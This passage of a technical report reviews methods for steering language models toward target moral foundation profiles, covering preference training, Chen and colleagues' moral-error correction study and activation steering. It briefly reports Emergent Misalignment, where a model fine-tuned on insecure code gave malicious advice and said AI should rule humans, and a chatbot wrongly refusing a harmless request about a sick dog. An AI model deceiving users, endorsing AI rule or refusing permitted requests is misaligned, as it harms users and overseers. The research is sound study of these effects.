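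*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to chatbots. It contains 38,000 replies that three older chatbots gave to questions from Reddit. For each reply, three workers each wrote a rule relevant to it, named the foundations behind the rule, recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, and wrote a better answer. Only a quarter of the 186 workers leaned conservative. When new annotators labelled the rules out of context, their agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 across the kinds of label, where 1 would be perfect.

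### A foundation label is not a weight

These labels can't be used directly as a target because they don't record which rule should take priority when two conflict. In one exchange, a user asks whether the chatbot ever smokes marijuana illegally, and it replies that it does, to relax, and that marijuana helps with anxiety. The corpus has two rules for this exchange. One is that breaking the law is wrong, which is labelled authority. The other is that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works, which is labelled care and liberty (a sixth foundation in this corpus). The reply breaks the first rule and fits the second.

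A foundation profile describes how much weight someone gives each foundation in a judgement. A high authority score doesn't necessarily mean that someone talks about authority more often. A foundation label also doesn't reliably show whether a rule endorses the foundation. The invented rule "It's fine to ignore a bad boss" could be labelled as authority, yet a model trained on many such rules would presumably respect authority less. Ziems and colleagues avoid this confusion for replies by recording agreement with the rule separately from its foundation.

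The proportions of the labels do not give a profile either. In the Twitter corpus, about 20 per cent of annotations mark care and 9 per cent mark purity. Hoover and colleagues chose most of the tweets with a program that searched for each virtue and vice in turn, so these figures partly reflect the search. The proportions also depend on the topic. The label for violations of purity applies to about 2 per cent of the All Lives Matter tweets and 14 per cent of the Hurricane Sandy tweets.

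### Three ways to turn labels into training

The simplest method is to train the model to predict texts that endorse one foundation, token by token, as in its original training. The model picks up whatever those texts have in common, so training it on tweets about loyalty also teaches it their hashtags, their anger and their writers' politics.

Forbes and colleagues tried a more controlled version, putting the desired labels in the input as special markers and training models to write a rule that fitted both the situation and the labels. Human raters scored how well the foundations of each rule matched the request. The trained models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, but rules drawn at random from the dataset scored 0.75. The largest model had clearly learned to write about the situation, with a relevance score of 2.65 out of 3 against 1.20 for random rules, but it had learned much less about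 matching the requested foundations. These models were of GPT-2's generation, and current ones would probably follow the markers better.

Preference training addresses the problem of weight more directly, because each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. Suppose the user's manager has told staff not to discuss budget cuts with clients, and a client the user likes is about to sign a contract that the cuts will affect. The user asks whether to warn her. An invented pair that ranks authority above care could be:

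- **Preferred:** "No. She may lose out, but your manager is entitled to make that decision. Raise your concern with him."
- **Rejected:** "Yes. Your manager is entitled to make that decision, but she may lose out. Tell her before she signs."

Both answers mention the same two considerations, so they might well get the same foundation label. They differ only in which consideration outweighs the other. The answers are also about equally long and polite, which makes it harder for the model to learn a preference for length or politeness instead.

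The usual training objective is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

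where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that the researcher sets. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the authority answer three times as likely as before and the care answer a third as likely, the bracket is about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.59.

The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so pairs that always favour authority push the model toward always choosing it. A researcher who wants a moderate weight could mark the authority answer as preferred in only 70 per cent of otherwise similar pairs. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ of the whole expression equals 0.7, which puts the bracket at $0.85/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, a model that was evenly split between the two answers would then choose authority 70 per cent of the time, as intended. With $\beta$ at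 0.1, the odds would shift by a factor of about 4,800, and the same model would choose authority almost every time. A moderate set of examples can therefore produce an extreme model, although training usually stops before the odds shift that far.

*Histoires Morales* (2025) introduces a French dataset of moral and immoral actions. The researchers trained a Mistral model on pairs that favoured either the moral or the immoral action, then checked which action was more predictable to the model. Training shifted the model's preference towards whichever kind of action the pairs favoured, and the effect grew with the number of examples. This is good evidence that preference pairs can change a model's moral choices. But the experiment didn't test whether they can make a model favour one legitimate moral concern over another, which a target profile requires.

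A third method uses a classifier as the reward. The model writes answers, a classifier trained on labelled text scores how strongly each one expresses authority, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This needs no hand-written pairs, but the score can again confuse mentioning authority with giving it weight. An answer that praises respect for the manager at length and then advises telling the client anyway could score well. The classifier also makes errors. Ren and colleagues' tweet-only version scored 57.3 on authority, and reinforcement learning tends to produce answers that exploit such errors.

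Training could skip the classifier and instead reward the model for questionnaire scores close to the target. The scores would probably then match the target, but the questionnaire would no longer be a test because the model had been trained on it.

### What training on moral errors achieved

*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study to train on foundation labels, aims instead to teach models to recognise what is wrong with a reply and repair it. Chen and colleagues were concerned that safety training often teaches models to react to offensive words, so that they miss hostile suggestions in polite language.

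They built two sets of training data. For subtle cases they took 23,600 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus. They gave another model, DeepSeek, the foundations, the verdict and the human correction for each one, and had it write out the reasoning in five steps:

1. what actions the reply mentions or implies;
2. what the consequences would be;
3. why those consequences involve the labelled foundations;
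4. why the reply agrees or disagrees with those foundations;
5. which actions to change to reach the corrected reply.

For openly toxic language, they used 2,000 other examples and a shorter procedure that finds and removes the offensive words. They fine-tuned three small models, with one to four billion parameters, on this reasoning and tested them on tasks that were partly new to the models. One test asked the models to repair harmful replies that users had obtained by getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The table shows the share of repaired replies that a GPT model judged harmless.

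| Model | Prompting only | Fine-tuned without reasoning | Fine-tuned with both kinds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | .574 | .605 | .900 |
| Llama 3B | .505 | .883 | .905 |
| Qwen3-4B | .602 | .889 | .944 |

The reasoning made a large difference to the smallest model and a modest one to the others. The shorter procedure reduced the average toxicity score to between .03 and .04, compared with more than .42 for models fine-tuned on the same data without reasoning. The models also did well on a test of social bias, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which kind of reasoning did better. The bias test also treats "cannot be determined" and similar answers as unbiased, so a model that had only become non-committal would do well.

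Foundation labels seem to have contributed little to the moral judgements. When Chen and colleagues replaced one model's predicted foundations with the correct ones, the accuracy of its judgements rose only from .656 to .676. They take this as evidence that the diagnosis depends on the foundations. It may, but such a small gain suggests that the judgements depend mostly on something else.

The researchers trained the models in moral judgement and correction, without aiming for a particular profile. They didn't give the models a moral foundations questionnaire before or after training. The training may still have changed the models' profiles. A mostly liberal group of workers supplied the verdicts and corrected replies in the training data, so a rise in care and fairness wouldn't be surprising, but nobody has measured whether this happened.

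### The missing experiment

The survey by Zangari and colleagues helps to explain this gap. It divides the field into work that trains models on foundation data and work that examines the foundations in a model's responses. The first kind mostly produces classifiers, which are judged by how well they match human labels, while the second studies existing models without changing them. Steering by fine-tuning would require both training a model toward a profile and then testing it with a questionnaire.

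A short search found no studies that fine-tune a model on partisan, religious or foundation-specific text and then give it a moral foundations questionnaire, and none that train toward a numerical profile and then test the result outside the questionnaire. The search was too short to rule out such studies. This report therefore has no fine-tuning figure to compare with the reductions in $d^2$ that Andersen and Dichas got from a persona, and any claim that fine-tuning reaches a target profile more accurately than a prompt is a guess for now.

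The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could write a few thousand pairs like the one about the manager, train one copy of a model to favour authority and another to favour care, and train a third on the same prompts with answers that differ only in style. The third copy would show how much of any shift comes from fine-tuning itself.

### What else the training might change

A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every task, so training on moral questions can affect its behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they trained on one kind of moral error and tested on others. These effects can also be harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, and said that AI should rule over humans.

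In one of their control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, and similar code didn't have this effect. The model in the main experiment had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as the code itself. Moral training data also has many such implications. A model trained to put the manager's instruction ahead of the client's interests could produce the preferred answer by learning that authority matters, that it should obey whoever gives the orders, or that it needn't worry much about other people.

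Betley and colleagues showed that narrow training can have broad effects, but they trained on covert sabotage and did not estimate the effect for moral profiles. Preferring authority over care is an ordinary human outlook, so the effect of training on it could be much weaker or absent. The frozen copy in the preference loss only partly protects against side effects, because it limits drift on the training prompts but not on other prompts. A researcher would have to look for side effects directly, for example by checking whether the authority-trained model complies with more harmful requests than the style-trained one.

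Prompting carries less of this risk because deleting a persona from the prompt restores the original model exactly. Fine-tuning can be undone only if someone has kept the old weights or stored the changes in a small, separate set of weights that can be detached. Users who receive only the altered model cannot undo the changes. A trained profile may also be lost in the next round of training, since ordinary post-training also changes how a model responds to steering.

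A persona takes minutes to write, but the model has to process it again with every request. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start and adds almost none per answer afterwards. With the batch size that Chen and colleagues used, one pass through their 23,600 examples takes 1,475 updates to the weights, and they allowed up to ten passes. That is manageable for a model of a few billion parameters, but representing each of the 48 countries in the moral stereotyping study would require 48 training runs, whereas personas would require only 48 short prompts.

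## How does activation steering move a foundation score?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it runs, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. Unlike a persona, it works only on open models such as Llama and Qwen, because the researcher needs access to those numbers.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. If one direction corresponds to care, shifting the vectors in that direction should change the model's answers to the care items.

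Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, tested an early related method, SARA, on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. SARA measures how similar the activations for a moral dilemma are to those for two statements, one that only duties matter and one that only consequences matter. It then multiplies the dilemma's activations by one plus the difference between the two similarities. With similarities of 0.6 to the duty statement and 0.4 to the consequence statement, the factor is 1.2. The dilemma was whether to report a parent who had committed a crime. In the published examples, the model recommended reporting the parent with or without steering, but steering shifted the reasons it gave toward duties or consequences as intended. Tlaie also gave several models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but only without steering, so the experiment doesn't show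 whether SARA can move a foundation score.

### From vignettes to a vector

Yu and colleagues measured foundation scores under steering in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They first ran each vignette in their expanded set through a model and recorded the activation at the vignette's last token. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole vignette.

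For a care vector, they average the activations of the 242 care scenes and subtract the average for the 216 scenes that only breach a social convention. Let $A$ be the set of care scenes, $B$ the set of convention scenes, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ the activation for scene $i$ at a given layer:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf{h}_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \mathbf{v}=\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{raw}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{raw}}\rVert}$$

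The second step divides the difference by its length, so the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ has a length of one and gives only a direction. For example, if a model used two numbers per token, the care scenes might average (4, 3) and the convention scenes (1, −1). The difference would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the steering vector would be (0.6, 0.8). The researchers compute one vector for each foundation at every layer.

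Averaging reduces irrelevant detail. One care scene takes place on a train and another on a sidewalk, and each setting affects the activations differently. If these effects are unrelated, averaging about 200 scenes makes them roughly 14 times smaller, while whatever the care scenes have in common remains. Subtracting the convention scenes then removes what both sets share, such as the opening words "You see".

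Because all the scenes show violations, the care vector points toward scenes of cruelty, not toward kindness or the belief that kindness matters. Steering a model in that direction might plausibly make it rate care as more important, because the topic of harm becomes more prominent, but it might equally make the model more callous. We can't predict which from how the vector is built.

Yu and colleagues checked the vectors by testing whether they also separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation from non-moral posts. They do, but only weakly. In a typical base model, a randomly chosen authority post lies further along the authority vector than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61 per cent of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Both results come from the layer where the separation was widest.

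### Setting the dose

To steer, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers a questionnaire item:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the foundation and a negative one pushes away from it. But the size of activations varies enormously between models. An $\alpha$ of 2 could swamp one model and barely touch another. Yu and colleagues therefore express the dose as a steering ratio,

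$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, measured on 10,000 ordinary web documents. If that average is 10, a ratio of 0.20 means adding a vector of length 2. Added at right angles to a typical activation, it would turn the activation by about 11 degrees and lengthen it by 2 per cent.

*Steering Language Models Toward Target Moral Foundation Profiles* uses seven values of the ratio $\rho$: −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. It scores the MFQ-2 at each ratio from the probabilities of the answer digits, then fits a straight line to the changes in score across the ratios. The slope of this line, $k^{\rho}$, is the dose-response slope, the number of points the score moves per unit of $\rho$. The slope per unit of $\alpha$ is $k_\alpha$, and $k^{\rho}=k_\alpha\,\bar r$.

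That leaves the choice of layer. The researchers try every layer and, for each foundation, keep the one that satisfies

$$L^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell}\;k_\alpha(\ell)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^2\ge 0.90,\;\; p\le 0.05,\;\; k_\alpha(\ell)>0.$$

The selected layer is the one with the steepest upward slope among those where the seven points lie close to a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. With seven points, an $R^2$ of 0.90 guarantees a $p$ below 0.002, so the condition on $p$ is redundant.

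Yu and colleagues rank the layers by $k_\alpha$ because activations usually get longer with depth. Suppose that a middle layer has a $k_\alpha$ of 0.2 and an average activation length of 10, and that a late layer has 0.1 and 40. Ranking by $k^{\rho}$ would favour the late layer, 4 to 2, although each unit added there has half the effect. But ranking by $k_\alpha$ favours shallow layers, because one unit is a larger fraction of a shorter activation. They say that the condition on $R^2$ prevents this and that the chosen layers fall in the middle or later part of the network, but they list layer 3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in their capability test.

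### How many points a score moves

Of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations, 68 met all three conditions at some layer. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruct version of Qwen3-30B.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an overall dose-response slope of 1.42, apparently the average of its five foundations. At the largest ratio, 0.20, this moves a score by

$$1.42\times 0.20\approx 0.28\text{ points}$$

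on a scale from 1 to 5. Since a foundation score is the average of six answers (twelve for fairness), it amounts to raising one or two of every six answers by a point. The foundations differ widely around this average:

| Foundation | Slope per unit of α | Estimated shift at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | 0.37 |
| Purity | 0.187 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.16 |
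| Authority | 0.041 | 0.08 |

The values in the last column are estimates, made by scaling the average shift of 0.28 in proportion to each foundation's slope. They are accurate only if the chosen layers have activations of similar length. Even if the layers don't, care moves almost six times as far as authority for the same added length.

These shifts are modest compared with those from a persona. Changing the dose from −0.20 to 0.20 moves the average Llama score by 0.57 points, or 14 per cent of the range. In the Norwegian study, switching between the individualizing and binding personas moved the three engaged models by 33 to 54 per cent of the maximum. The comparison is rough because the models and questionnaires were different and those personas were extreme. Still, it gives no reason to think activation steering is the stronger method at doses that leave the model otherwise intact.

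The figure of 68 out of 70 is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. The base version of Mistral-7B met the conditions on all five foundations with an overall slope of 0.13. Its scores move linearly, but by less than 0.03 points at the largest ratio, which is too small to amount to much of a change in moral outlook.

### The layer and the result come from the same test

Yu and colleagues chose each layer because it gave the steepest rise on the MFQ-2, then reported the rise on the same questionnaire. The best of 32 results is usually better than the same layer would achieve on new questions, though how much better is unknown. The readings involve no random sampling, so sampling noise can't inflate the best result, but a layer can still score well because it suits the wording of six particular items.

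The selection also makes the count of 68 less impressive. A small enough push in any direction nearly always changes the score roughly in a straight line. Suppose that a direction with no moral meaning has an even chance of raising the score at any given layer. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so 32 layers might amount to only five independent tries. The score would still rise in at least one of those tries 31 times out of 32, or 97 per cent of the time, which matches the researchers' success rate. Most of the count could therefore come from the search, though this doesn't show that the vectors are meaningless.

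A random vector would probably produce a smaller slope than 1.42. To check this, the researchers could put a few hundred random directions through the same search and count how often one does as well as the care vector. They could also choose the layer using half the items and report the slope on the other half. They report neither test. Their best defence is that vectors applied at layers chosen by their search also shift answers on questionnaires from outside the theory, often in the expected direction.

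Adding the vectors changes the answers. It is less certain that the vectors' moral content causes the change, or that the slopes would be as steep on new questions.

### Steering with ten sparse features

A single vector built from averages may mix several things together. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with smaller components, which they took from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

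$$\mathbf{h}\approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the text, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features but uses only 64 for any one token. This limit tends to make each feature more specialised, so people can often guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

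For each foundation, the researchers picked the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's vector. They scaled these directions to equal length, added them, and scaled the sum to length one. The sum is then as long as the foundation's vector, so a given ratio produces an equally large push with either one.

Four models had suitable autoencoders, giving 20 combinations of model and foundation. The ten features gave a steeper slope than the original vector in 17 of these combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features noticeably moved the loyalty and authority scores, which the original vectors had barely shifted.

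Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training merges respect for authority with following conventions. Subtracting the convention scenes would then remove part of the authority signal, and the autoencoder's features would restore it. That fits the results for authority and loyalty. A simpler explanation, which also covers the other foundations, is that an average difference between two sets of scenes contains leftover components that use up part of the vector's length but that later layers may ignore. The autoencoder learned its features from a large amount of ordinary text, so they're more likely to be directions that the model uses.

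The features may also just disturb the model more than the original vector does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with them at a ratio of 0.20 lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the original vector. In the other three models the loss was no more than 1.3 points, so disturbance can't be the whole explanation. Steering with ten unrelated features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

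The meaning of the features is also uncertain. GPT-5.1 described them from the texts that activated them most, and human experts corrected about 8 per cent of its descriptions. The authority features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "Mandated frameworks and guidelines," which is reasonable, and "Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles," which isn't obviously moral. The paper's text describes one feature as emotional distress, but a table describes the same feature as organisational management. The procedure found no feature with a confident label for loyalty, although the ten it used still moved the loyalty score.

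### What steering costs in general ability

Steering would be useless if it raised the care score by making the model incoherent, so Yu and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from mathematics to law. They asked 11 of the 14 models the same 2,000 questions with and without steering. The table gives the largest loss in percentage points for four pairs of base and instruct models.

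| Model | Layer steered | Score without steering | Largest loss, ratios up to 0.20 | Largest loss, ratios up to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 14 | 60.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 14 | 62.90 | 0.60 | 2.85 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 31 | 56.40 | 2.25 | 4.65 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 11 | 57.65 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18 | 68.90 | 2.15 | 5.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 3 | 70.40 | 0 | 0 |
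| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 25 | 76.65 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 15 | 75.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At ratios up to 0.20, the Mistral base model loses 2.25 points, the most of any of the 11 models. Doubling the ratio roughly doubles the loss in the two most affected models, so the main experiment used ratios only up to 0.20.

The instruct version of Qwen3-30B, one of the 11 models, adds nothing to this evidence. It scored 26.45 per cent before steering, and guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so its score had almost no room to fall.

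The test is also undemanding, because it steers the model at only one token and then reads a single answer letter from the probabilities. A deployed chatbot would write hundreds of tokens under steering, and small errors could accumulate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity. Still, the result shows that steering at this strength leaves the knowledge needed to answer an exam question largely intact.

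### Post-training makes some models easier to steer and others harder

Base models have only learned to predict text. Post-training turns them into instruct models, which follow instructions and usually decline harmful requests. The same steering ratio can have a very different effect before and after this training, and the direction of the change depends on the model family.

In Llama-3.1-8B the overall slope rose from 0.41 in the base model to 1.42 in the instruct model. In Mistral-7B it rose from 0.13 to 2.62, enough for a shift of about half a point at the largest ratio. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the base slopes were roughly two to four times as steep as the instruct slopes across four sizes and versions.

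The vectors also changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral Reddit posts fell on the wrong side of the non-moral ones at 33 per cent of layers in the base version, but at only 4 per cent in the instruct version. Llama's training seems to have oriented the moral directions more consistently across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, labelled and non-moral posts became harder to tell apart on all five foundations.

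Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure that the base model already has. The Llama-3.1-8B comparison supports this best, because the layer listed for the capability test is the same in the base and instruct models. The Qwen comparisons are less secure because the listed layers differ: 18 in the base model and 3 in the instruct model for Qwen2.5-7B, and 25 and 15 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers argue that $k^{\rho}$ tends to be larger at deeper layers, so some of Qwen's apparent loss may come from steering the instruct models at shallower layers. Layer depth can't explain the rise in Mistral, where the base model was steered at the deeper layer.

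Another possible reason is how confident the model is in its answers. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between 4 and 5 on an item, and steering raises the logit of 5 by half a unit relative to 4. The probability of 5 goes from .50 to .62, and the item score rises by 0.12. If the probability of 5 had started at .98, the same logit change would raise it only to about .988, and the score would rise by less than 0.01. Post-training that makes a model more confident would therefore flatten its slope even if it left the model's moral directions unchanged. The researchers don't separate this effect from a change in how the model represents morality.

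A vector and steering strength tuned on a base model may not suit the chatbot made from it. The split between families is based on models from only three developers, which isn't enough to predict what another company's post-training would do.

### One pair of Norwegian sentences

Andersen and Dichas got far worse results from activation steering. They used activation addition, a method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, in its simplest form. Each vector came from a single pair of sentences. The individualizing pair, in translation, was "I care deeply about protecting vulnerable people and ensuring that everyone is treated fairly" and "I don't care about vulnerable people or about fairness." A second pair did the same for loyalty, authority and tradition, and a third set loyalty to family, group and country against betraying them. The procedure differs from that of Yu and colleagues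 at every step:

| | 14-model study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind a vector | More than 200 scenes on each side | One sentence on each side |
| Activation recorded | Last token | Average of all tokens |
| Layer | Best one for each model and foundation | Layer 15 in every model |
| Size of the push | Up to 20% of the usual activation length | Five times the raw difference |
| Tokens changed | Last token of the prompt | Every token |

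With steering, each of the two Qwen3 models scored nearly the same on all five foundations. Under the loyalty vector, each model's five scores were within 0.13 points of one another on a scale from 6 to 36. Under the individualizing vector, Qwen3-14B scored about 8.8 on every foundation, which is an average answer of about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Under the binding vector, it scored about 7.0 on every foundation, an average answer of about 1.2.

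The model's distance from the Norwegian average, $d^2$, rose from 9.0 to 31.5 with the individualizing vector and 38.4 with the binding vector. If Norwegian scores are roughly normal, fewer than one person in 100,000 has a $d^2$ of 31.5 or more. A person with such scores would be indifferent to nearly every moral concern, but the model may simply have been producing the digit 1 whatever the question. Andersen and Dichas didn't check this by repeating the steering with the answer scale reversed, where a model stuck on 1 would have scored near the top.

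Gemma 4 kept a varied profile, but its scores often moved in the wrong direction. The individualizing vector lowered care from 34.7 to 28.6 and fairness from 34.7 to 32.9, and the binding vector slightly lowered all three binding foundations. The loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it raised authority and purity at least as much. Reversing it to push toward betrayal also raised loyalty, by 1.0 point. Yet this reversed vector gave Gemma 4 a $d^2$ of 1.87, the closest match to the Norwegian average of any steering vector. All five scores ended up moderately above the Norwegian means, a pattern that $d^2$ penalises only lightly.

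Andersen and Dichas name the single pair of sentences as a plausible cause of the collapse. One pair is a weak basis for a vector because, with no other pairs to average over, the vector contains every difference between the two sentences, including the word "not," their emotional tone and their length. This could easily explain why Gemma 4 moved in the wrong direction. It explains the collapse less well, because a small push in a poorly chosen direction should do little harm.

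The fixed layer is an even weaker explanation. Yu and colleagues list layer 15 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and neither model broke down. Layer 15 therefore isn't unsuitable in general, though Qwen3-14B is a later model and may be organised differently.

The size of the push is the likeliest culprit. Andersen and Dichas didn't scale the vector to a standard length, so its steering ratio is

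$$\rho=\frac{5\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{\bar r}.$$

The push would stay within 0.20 only if the average activations of the two sentences differed by no more than 4 per cent of the usual activation length. Two sentences with opposite meanings probably differ by more. If they differed by 20 per cent, the push would be as large as the activation itself. The push also applied to every token, so it distorted the model's reading of the question and answer options as well as its reply.

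The researchers chose the steering strength on NorMistral-7B, trying 5, 10, 15 and 20 and keeping the smallest. This model was a poor choice for the test because it had failed the attention check and barely responded to the personas. With the binding vector, its answers took four distinct values at a strength of 5, two at 15 and only one at 20. Andersen and Dichas take this steady decline as evidence that the collapse isn't caused by a poorly chosen strength. But steering too strongly would also produce a steady decline, and they tried nothing below 5.

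The two studies differ in language, models and questionnaire as well as in method, so none of these explanations has been isolated. An easy test would be to run the Norwegian pairs on Qwen3-14B at strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and record the steering ratio. If the profile did not collapse at low strengths but still moved the wrong way, the steering strength would explain the collapse and the sentence pairs would explain the direction. For now, the Norwegian result is good evidence that this setup fails but weak evidence against activation steering in general.

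### Vectors from vice to virtue

A vector can also point from violating a foundation to upholding it. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, built such vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used pairs of sentences, written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, that begin alike and end in opposite ways. In one pair, the narrator at an animal shelter either shows compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. The dataset has 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples, and people did not check it on a large scale. For each foundation, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the vice sentences from that of the virtue sentences, then added the difference, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the model's activations as it wrote.

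They chose the layer more carefully than Yu and colleagues. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier to recognise which of the five foundations a sentence concerned and whether it showed the virtue or the vice. The classifier at layer 17 was the most accurate, at 65.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The choice of layer didn't depend on the effect of steering, so it can't have inflated that effect.

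GPT-5 judged whether the steered model's completions of neutral openings showed virtue, vice or neither. The table gives the percentage that showed virtue.

| Foundation | λ = −2 | No steering | λ = +1 | λ = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 88 | 92 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 66 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 69 | 61 |
| Authority | 17 | 55 | 81 | 87 |
| Purity | 17 | 65 | 81 | 90 |

These effects are large, and they appear in free text, whereas a questionnaire would record only the model's choice of digit. Given an opening about an elderly woman dropping her groceries, the model wrote at $\lambda = -2$ that the narrator was too busy to help, and at $+2$ that the narrator offered to carry them. Hu and colleagues say that virtuous responses pass 85 per cent across the foundations, but the figures they report are 76 per cent for fairness and 61 per cent for loyalty. The loyalty figure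 also peaks at $\lambda = 1$ and then declines.

However, a higher share of virtue is not the same as a higher foundation score. The authority vector makes a pupil grateful to a teacher instead of angry, which could reflect respect for authority or general good nature. When Hu and colleagues had the model describe the vectors, it described the authority vector as "Justice" and linked the purity vector to doing good and avoiding harm. The vectors may share a large component of general goodness. The researchers didn't give the steered model a moral foundations questionnaire, so whether its profile changed is unknown.

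The researchers used the Chinese data mainly to test whether moral directions are the same in both languages, by training classifiers in one language and testing them in the other. Classifiers transferred better from Chinese to English for care, by 28 percentage points, and better from English to Chinese for the virtue side of purity, by 30. Hu and colleagues attribute these gaps to culture, such as a broader Confucian idea of benevolence. The word lists behind the sentences could also explain the gaps, since the Chinese list puts refusing bribes under loyalty and public protest under violations of authority. The researchers report no test of steering the model in one language with a vector from the other.

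Their practical aim was safety. Chatbots sometimes comply with harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones, and fixing one fault often worsens the other. Hu and colleagues claim to reduce both with a method that steers only when it detects a moral violation. The classifier gives a probability $P_f$ that the text shows the vice of foundation $f$, and this sets the strength of that foundation's vector:

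$$\alpha_f=\max(0,\;P_f-\tau)\,\lambda_{\text{base}}$$

With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.2, a cruelty probability of 0.7 activates the care vector at half the base strength, while a probability of 0.15 leaves it off. The model then receives the sum of the five weighted vectors.

On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the steered model complied with 19.66 per cent of attacks. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, it wrongly refused 2.00 per cent. Both rates were higher without steering and with a constant push. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, the original model refused, while the steered one suggested vets and a humane society. Hu and colleagues say they set the threshold of 0.2 by inspecting the classifier. However, it also gave the best result on both benchmarks in their sweep of thresholds from 0 to 0.4, so the improvement may be smaller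 on requests not used in the sweep.

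## Can one foundation be moved without the others?

A target profile specifies all five scores, so steering must change the intended score without pushing the others off target. To bring Qwen3-14B to the Norwegian average, for example, a researcher would have to lower its purity score by almost seven points without also lowering its loyalty and authority scores.

### How much spillover is acceptable?

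Under a strict standard, the other four scores don't move at all. But the foundations correlate in people, so a looser standard would let the other scores move as much as those correlations predict. Going by the Norwegian correlations, someone who scores 5.7 points above average on loyalty should score about 3.7 points above average on authority, 4.0 on purity, 1.9 on care and 1.4 on fairness.

The strict standard suits research on whether a model represents loyalty separately from authority. People rarely have only one raised score, so the looser standard is better suited to making a model answer like a believable person who values loyalty.

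The looser standard can also allow too much unintended shift. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models along one of two cultural axes also shifted them along the other, and suggests that this reflects a real dependency, since the axes correlate at .474 across countries. If both axes have the same spread, that correlation accounts for an unintended shift about half as large as the intended one, and anything beyond that comes from the model or the method.

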